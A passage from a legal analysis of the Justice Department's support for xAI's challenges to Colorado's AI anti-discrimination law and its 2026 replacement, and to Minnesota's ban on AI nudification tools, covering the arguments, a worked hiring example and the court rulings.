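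The choice of claim also made it easy for the department to join the case under section 902 of the Civil Rights Act (42 U.S.C. 2000h-2), which Domenico held gave the United States an "unconditional right" to do so. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, signed the required certificate.

PPC Land also reports that the department asked the court to block enforcement of the law entirely, while xAI asked only for an order protecting itself. If the case had gone further, Colorado could have argued that the department needed an injury of its own to obtain that broader order.

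Greta Gieseke filed the motion and attached complaint for the United States, and Eric Sell and Joshua Zuckerman also appeared as its lawyers that day. The press release does not mention the AI Litigation Task Force. It quotes the heads of the Civil Division, which supplies members to the task force, and the Civil Rights Division, which Bondi's memorandum did not list. The filing carried out the policy in Trump's order, but the release does not show whether the task force, as a unit, ran the case.

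### A hiring tool with unequal pass rates

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen 100 job applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The tool scores each applicant out of 100 and passes those with at least 70. Fifty applicants from group A and thirty from group B pass, so group B's pass rate is 60% of group A's. Under federal guidelines from 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of disparate impact, but such a ratio does not prove that the employer broke the law.

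SB24-205 would have required the employer to consider the gap in its annual assessment and take reasonable care over the risk that the gap was unlawful. It did not require the employer to pass equal numbers from each group. If the employer concluded that the tool had caused algorithmic discrimination, it would have had to tell the attorney general.

The department's argument is about how a cautious employer would respond. Twenty more applicants from group B would have passed if the group had matched group A's pass rate. If a court counted each of those as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. The employer cannot be sure in advance whether a court would find the gap unlawful, so the cheapest protection may be to lower group B's pass mark to, say, 62, so that fifty of its applicants pass. An applicant from group B who scores 65 then passes, while an applicant from group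 A with the same score fails. The department regards this as discrimination that the state has compelled "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness" against the employer.

Defenders of the law can reply that Colorado could not authorise separate pass marks because federal law already forbids them. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes.

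The employer should instead find out why the gap exists. Suppose the tool deducts points for breaks in employment, which turn out not to predict job performance. If the employer removes the deduction and 48 people from group A and 42 from group B pass, the ratio rises to 87.5%, and the same rule applies to everyone. But if the gap comes from a skill the job requires, and no equally effective test would produce a smaller gap, the employer can generally keep the tool. The 50–30 split would then not be "unlawful", so it would not be algorithmic discrimination.

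Disparate impact law has worked roughly this way since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required diplomas and test scores unrelated to the jobs. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. xAI relies on this body of law when it argues that SB24-205 adds little because existing statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same areas. It also cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant used Title VII to challenge AI screening software.

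The department's argument is hard to confine to AI. Title VII also gives the employer in this example a reason to worry about the 50–30 split. If that kind of pressure is enough to make a law unconstitutional, much of federal employment law could be unconstitutional too.

Some judges might accept that result. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for firefighters after New Haven discarded a promotion exam on which white candidates had outperformed minority candidates. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection, which it has not yet done. The department can also point out that SB24-205 required companies to look for risks and act on them in advance, while under Title VII an employer is liable only once someone proves a case. Still, requiring companies to investigate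 a gap falls short of requiring them to sort applicants by race.

The department's objection to the exemption is stronger. If the employer had used another AI tool only to find and invite more applicants from group B, SB24-205 would have permitted this even if the tool passed over similar people from group A. The state law itself would therefore have treated discrimination differently according to its purpose. xAI exaggerates when it calls the exemption a safe harbour for any model built to increase diversity, since the exemption covers only widening the applicant pool, not hiring decisions. A court could also have struck down the exemption and left the duty of care in place.

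### The pause in enforcement and the replacement law

The parties agreed on a pause, which Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved on 27 April. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) bars Weiser from starting enforcement or an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The other deadlines in the case are on hold.

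The order's wording does not limit the pause to xAI, so it appears to protect every developer and deployer. The order also covers any law replacing SB24-205 that the legislature enacted in the same session. The judge only approved an agreement on timing and did not find that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, the diversity exemption, the annual impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. The law no longer covers legal services.

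The new law mostly requires disclosure. A business must give notice before it uses an automated system to materially influence an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give businesses information on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible. The legislature provided $46,190 for enforcement, which it expected to require 0.4 of a full-time employee.

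In the hiring example, the new law would entitle the 120 rejected applicants to an explanation, but it would not require the employer to investigate the 50–30 gap. An applicant could still sue under the state's existing discrimination law. Section 1707 of the new law divides fault between the developer and the employer in such a suit, and the developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended.

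### How far the suit caused the repeal

Colorado's leaders had wanted to change SB24-205 almost from the start. Polis expressed reservations when he signed it, including that it regulated results regardless of intent. In May 2025, he and Weiser asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. That August, Weiser called it "really problematic", and legislators considered repealing most of it but only delayed it from February to June 2026. This account comes from xAI's complaint, which cites it as evidence that the law was flawed.

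On 17 March 2026, more than three weeks before xAI sued, a working group that Polis had convened published a draft that removed the duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the draft also made a developer's liability depend on whether the business had used the tool as designed. Both changes are in the final law, so xAI and the department can take little credit for its content.

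The suit probably made the rewrite somewhat more likely to pass. The legislature had failed to agree on a rewrite in 2025, and in late April 2026 the new draft still had no bill number with 16 days left in the session, as Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, reported. The suit gave legislators another reason to act, but the old law was due to take effect on 30 June, and that deadline would have put pressure on them anyway. The court-ordered pause in April may even have reduced the urgency, since it stopped enforcement of the old law whether or not a new one passed. Companies clearly would not have had that pause without the suit.

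### The case in December 2026

The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its repeal of the 2024 law, SB24-205, starts the same day, except for a few provisions, mainly on rulemaking, and nothing in the new act postpones the old law's start date of 30 June 2026. SB24-205 thus appears to have been formally in force for six months without enforcement, although the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that the replacement meant it would never take effect. Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, noted that Weiser had confirmed he would not enforce the old law over the summer, and the April order prevented him from enforcing it anyway.

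This affects whether the federal claims are moot, meaning that a ruling could no longer make a practical difference. They are probably not quite moot while SB24-205 remains law. From 1 January they almost certainly will be, at least as the department has written them, because the duty and the exemption the department challenges will both be gone. Colorado law normally preserves penalties for violations committed before a repeal, but the April order bars Weiser from pursuing them.

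Replacing a law does not always end a challenge to it. In *Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors v. City of Jacksonville* (1993), the Supreme Court let contractors continue an equal protection challenge because the city's new programme of racial preferences harmed them in the same basic way as the old one. The department would struggle to argue that SB 26-189 causes the same basic harm as the law it replaced. It could argue that section 1707 still encourages developers to adjust their models by race or sex, but the section relies on existing discrimination law, which the department would then have to challenge directly.

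xAI has more left to argue about, since developers must still disclose information and the new law may still reach some decisions made outside the state. Its position is weaker than before, however. The required documents are more factual, and the law excludes a general chatbot if its developer neither markets it for important decisions nor lets customers use it for them. Grok's consumer version probably qualifies. If xAI amends its complaint and drops the equal protection claim, the department will also lose its easiest basis for staying in the case.

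The next step depends on the state's rules, which the attorney general must adopt by 1 January. His office published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. The attorney general's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw's letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), objected that such a promise does not bind the state.

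The April order binds Colorado, and for now it gives companies more protection than the promise does. In mid-November the Clearinghouse docket showed no request for an injunction, no amended complaint and no dismissal. If the attorney general adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January to request an injunction. Businesses must comply with the new law from 1 January, but the attorney general cannot enforce it until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's request. The order does not cover what happens if xAI never files a request. Colorado would then probably have to ask the court to lift the pause.

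## Minnesota's ban on AI nudification tools

Minnesota has kept its law and defended it in court, unlike Colorado, which replaced its law within weeks of xAI's suit. Judges have therefore had to rule on Minnesota's law, but so far only on whether to block it while the case continues. The state House passed the bill, HF 1606, by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

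### What the law forbids

HF 1606 applies to the companies behind the tools, not to the people who use them. The Minnesota Legislature's enacted text, *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting a user "nudify" an image or video with it, or from doing so on the user's behalf. It also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service.

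An image is nudified if it shows an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that the original did not show, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person depicted. Legislators took the definition of "intimate part" from the state's law on sex crimes. The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast "of a human being", which, read literally, includes a man's chest. The ban does not apply to a service that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from the user.

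The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. People shown in the images can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages. The act has no exception for images made with the person's consent or for companies that tried to prevent the images.

Suppose a man uploads a photo of himself in a winter coat and asks Grok to show him in swimming trunks. He is identifiable, and the new image shows his chest, which the original did not. If the result looks real, xAI has probably broken Minnesota's law, even though he asked for the picture and nobody else has seen it. xAI would not have broken the law if the original had already shown him shirtless or if Grok had drawn him as a cartoon.

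Legislators had more serious cases in mind. At a committee hearing in February, three women testified that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them and dozens of others. In late 2025, after xAI added a photo-editing feature, Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) cites this estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

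### xAI's suit and the state's reply

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories: that the law restricts speech because of its content, and that it is overbroad, meaning that it forbids too much lawful speech along with the unlawful kind.

xAI does not dispute the state's interest in banning people from distributing AI-made nude images of real people without their consent, Fortune (2026) reported. It objects that the law also forbids images people consented to or made of themselves, covers body parts people routinely show in public, and offers no "safe harbor" to companies that make good-faith efforts to block misuse. xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot. That is the maximum,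 and a court could impose far less.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office first argued that xAI cannot sue on behalf of its users, because the company bans nudification, suspends the accounts of people who do it and has sued some of them. This argument is somewhat persuasive for users who want to undress strangers in pictures, but less so for the man in the winter coat, whose picture xAI has no obvious reason to forbid. xAI faces the penalty in either case.

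The state also argued that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because its image generator, Grok Imagine, is a tool and the complaint describes the output as images "that users create". That description is awkward for xAI, which argued in Colorado that designing an AI model is a form of expression. But the state's related claim that HF 1606 regulates a tool and not content is hard to accept, because whether the law applies to an edit depends on what the finished picture shows.

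Minnesota has a stronger argument about the law's legitimate uses. Under *Moody*, xAI's challenge to the whole law fails unless the law's unconstitutional uses clearly outweigh its constitutional ones. The First Amendment protects neither obscenity nor child sexual abuse material, and Minnesota's Supreme Court has upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent. Minnesota also points out in its brief that xAI reported more than 70,000 cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, but gave no comparable figure for the lawful images it says the ban would suppress.

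The state had more trouble answering xAI's examples. One was a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. Minnesota replied that the law exempts parody because it covers only realistic images, and that a satirist could make the picture in Photoshop. The parody answer confuses being a joke with being unrealistic, since viewers can recognise a picture as a joke and still think the chest is the politician's own. The Photoshop answer matters only if the law forbids the Grok version. The state also accepted that the law applies when AI puts a fully clothed person into a Speedo, on the ground that the person did not choose to appear that way. That reasoning does not cover people who edit their own photos.

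The law's lack of a knowledge requirement may be the hardest part to defend. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them, because cautious sellers would stop stocking lawful books too. An AI company facing $500,000 per mistake might likewise refuse many harmless edits. Minnesota could reply that Grok makes the image itself, unlike a bookseller who stocks books written by others, and that xAI can switch off the editing feature selectively.

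### The Justice Department's statement of interest

The department filed its statement of interest on 18 August, the day before the hearing on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Stanley Woodward, the task force's vice chair, signed it. Unlike in Colorado, the United States did not become a party. The department did not ask for an injunction, and The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that it took no position on whether the judge should grant one.

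Most of the reported argument is a comparison with federal law. The department cited the PROTECT Act, which deals with child sexual abuse material, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in 2025. The latter makes it a crime to publish intimate images of adults without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. HF 1606 has none of the three limits that the department says federal law contains: a person must act knowingly, matters of public concern are exempt, and images of adults are covered only where they did not consent.

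Its example was an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota's law would cover and federal law would not. The example is fair if the man is identifiable and wore a shirt in the original photo, and the state's position on the Speedo supports it.

A state may generally regulate more strictly than Congress does, so the comparison does not make HF 1606 invalid. The comparison could still help xAI show that a narrower law would work. Minnesota answers that the federal statutes operate only after an image has been made, found and reported, and that more than half of victims do not know who made the images of them. The state pointed to the volume of illegal images on Grok as proof that existing laws had failed. That volume is weak evidence about whether the 48-hour rule works, though, because platforms did not have to comply with it until May 2026.

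The department seems not to have argued that federal law preempts HF 1606. Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026) describes the filing as "comparing and contrasting" state and federal law, and neither The Next Web nor Raw Story reports a preemption argument. Such an argument would have been difficult, since a company can obey both governments by blocking nudified images and removing any that get through, and xAI had not raised preemption itself.

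It is a little surprising that these accounts also don't mention an argument about interstate commerce, the first ground in Trump's order. HF 1606 lets a Minnesota resident sue over a nudified image and contains no requirement that the image was made in Minnesota. A Minnesotan could apparently sue xAI over a picture that a Texan made in Texas. The Eighth Circuit's ruling on drug prices also binds the trial court in Minnesota.

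The department invoked the policy in the December 2025 order, contrasting a single national standard with "50 discordant state ones". Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* reports that it also warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security". A burden on the AI industry does not make a law violate the First Amendment. It could matter to the public-interest part of the test for an injunction, but the department was not asking for one.

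The federal government was more aggressive towards another Minnesota law from the same session, a ban on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It sued over the ban in May in *United States v. Minnesota*, which the state's brief cites.

### Child safety

Trump's order says that its proposed federal statute should not preempt state child-safety laws, and the filing seems inconsistent with that promise if HF 1606 is such a law. Jess Hanson, the bill's House sponsor, describes it as "designed to protect children from sexual exploitation". Much of the evidence before the legislature concerned children, including boys who had made fake nude images of their classmates. The injunction xAI wanted would also have stopped the state from enforcing the ban when the image showed a child.

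The administration can answer that the exception limits only what it asks of Congress, and that HF 1606 covers adults as well as children. The department told the court that it shared Minnesota's goal of fighting sexual abuse imagery. Its reported objections mostly concern adults: people who consent, people who edit their own photos and the man in the pool. On this reading, the department was defending adults' lawful images without challenging protections for children.

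The second reading fits the department's arguments better, but the first is closer to their practical effect. The department could have urged the judge to leave the ban in force for images of children, but the published accounts do not report that it did. It also had little need to enter the case, because xAI's lawyers were already making the same points about consent and breadth.

Some critics suspect a different motive. Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, asks whether the department was protecting national security or doing a favour for Musk, whom the column calls Trump's biggest donor. Klasfeld also notes that the American Civil Liberties Union's Minnesota branch and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, had concerns about the law's reach. The administration is therefore not alone in objecting to the law, whatever its reasons.

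### The rulings

xAI first asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until a court can consider an injunction. District Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused it on 31 July. xAI had filed the motion only three days before the law took effect and nearly three months after Walz signed it, which Frank thought "suggests that harm is not immediate".

Frank refused the preliminary injunction on 4 September for much the same reason. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as writing that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted sooner. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "steeply" favoured the state. xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users out of concern about fines, according to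 MPR News (2026). Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, so he did not rule on its free-speech claim or the department's comparison with federal law.

Recent precedent supported taking delay seriously. In February the Eighth Circuit had refused to block Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes because a state legislator waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. xAI had waited less than three months before seeking its own.

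xAI appealed the same day and asked Frank to block the law during the appeal. He refused again, for the same reasons, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, published on 9 September. The company then took its request to the Eighth Circuit, where it disputed the finding of delay and pointed to Grok's "rigorous protections" against such images, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

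On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted it. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). xAI had asked Frank to stop enforcement only against xAI, so other companies may still have to comply, although news reports describe the law as blocked.

The order reveals little about what the judges thought of the government's arguments. Courts normally consider a party's chance of winning before they block a law during an appeal, so the panel probably saw some merit in xAI's case. It may have thought the law too broad, or mainly disagreed with Frank that a wait of less than three months disproved irreparable harm. The department had not addressed the delay, as far as the published accounts show. Its points about breadth overlapped with xAI's, so the panel could have concluded from xAI's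 brief alone that the law was too broad.

The appeal was still pending on 4 November, when Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, wrote that it might settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be held liable. No ruling has surfaced since. The Eighth Circuit could avoid that question by deciding only whether Frank was right about delay and harm and sending the case back to him. The department is not publicly known to have filed a brief in the appeal, although federal rules let the United States do so without the court's permission.

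The department has also backed xAI in Mississippi, where the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company over pollution. The case does not involve a state AI law, so it falls outside the task force's mandate.
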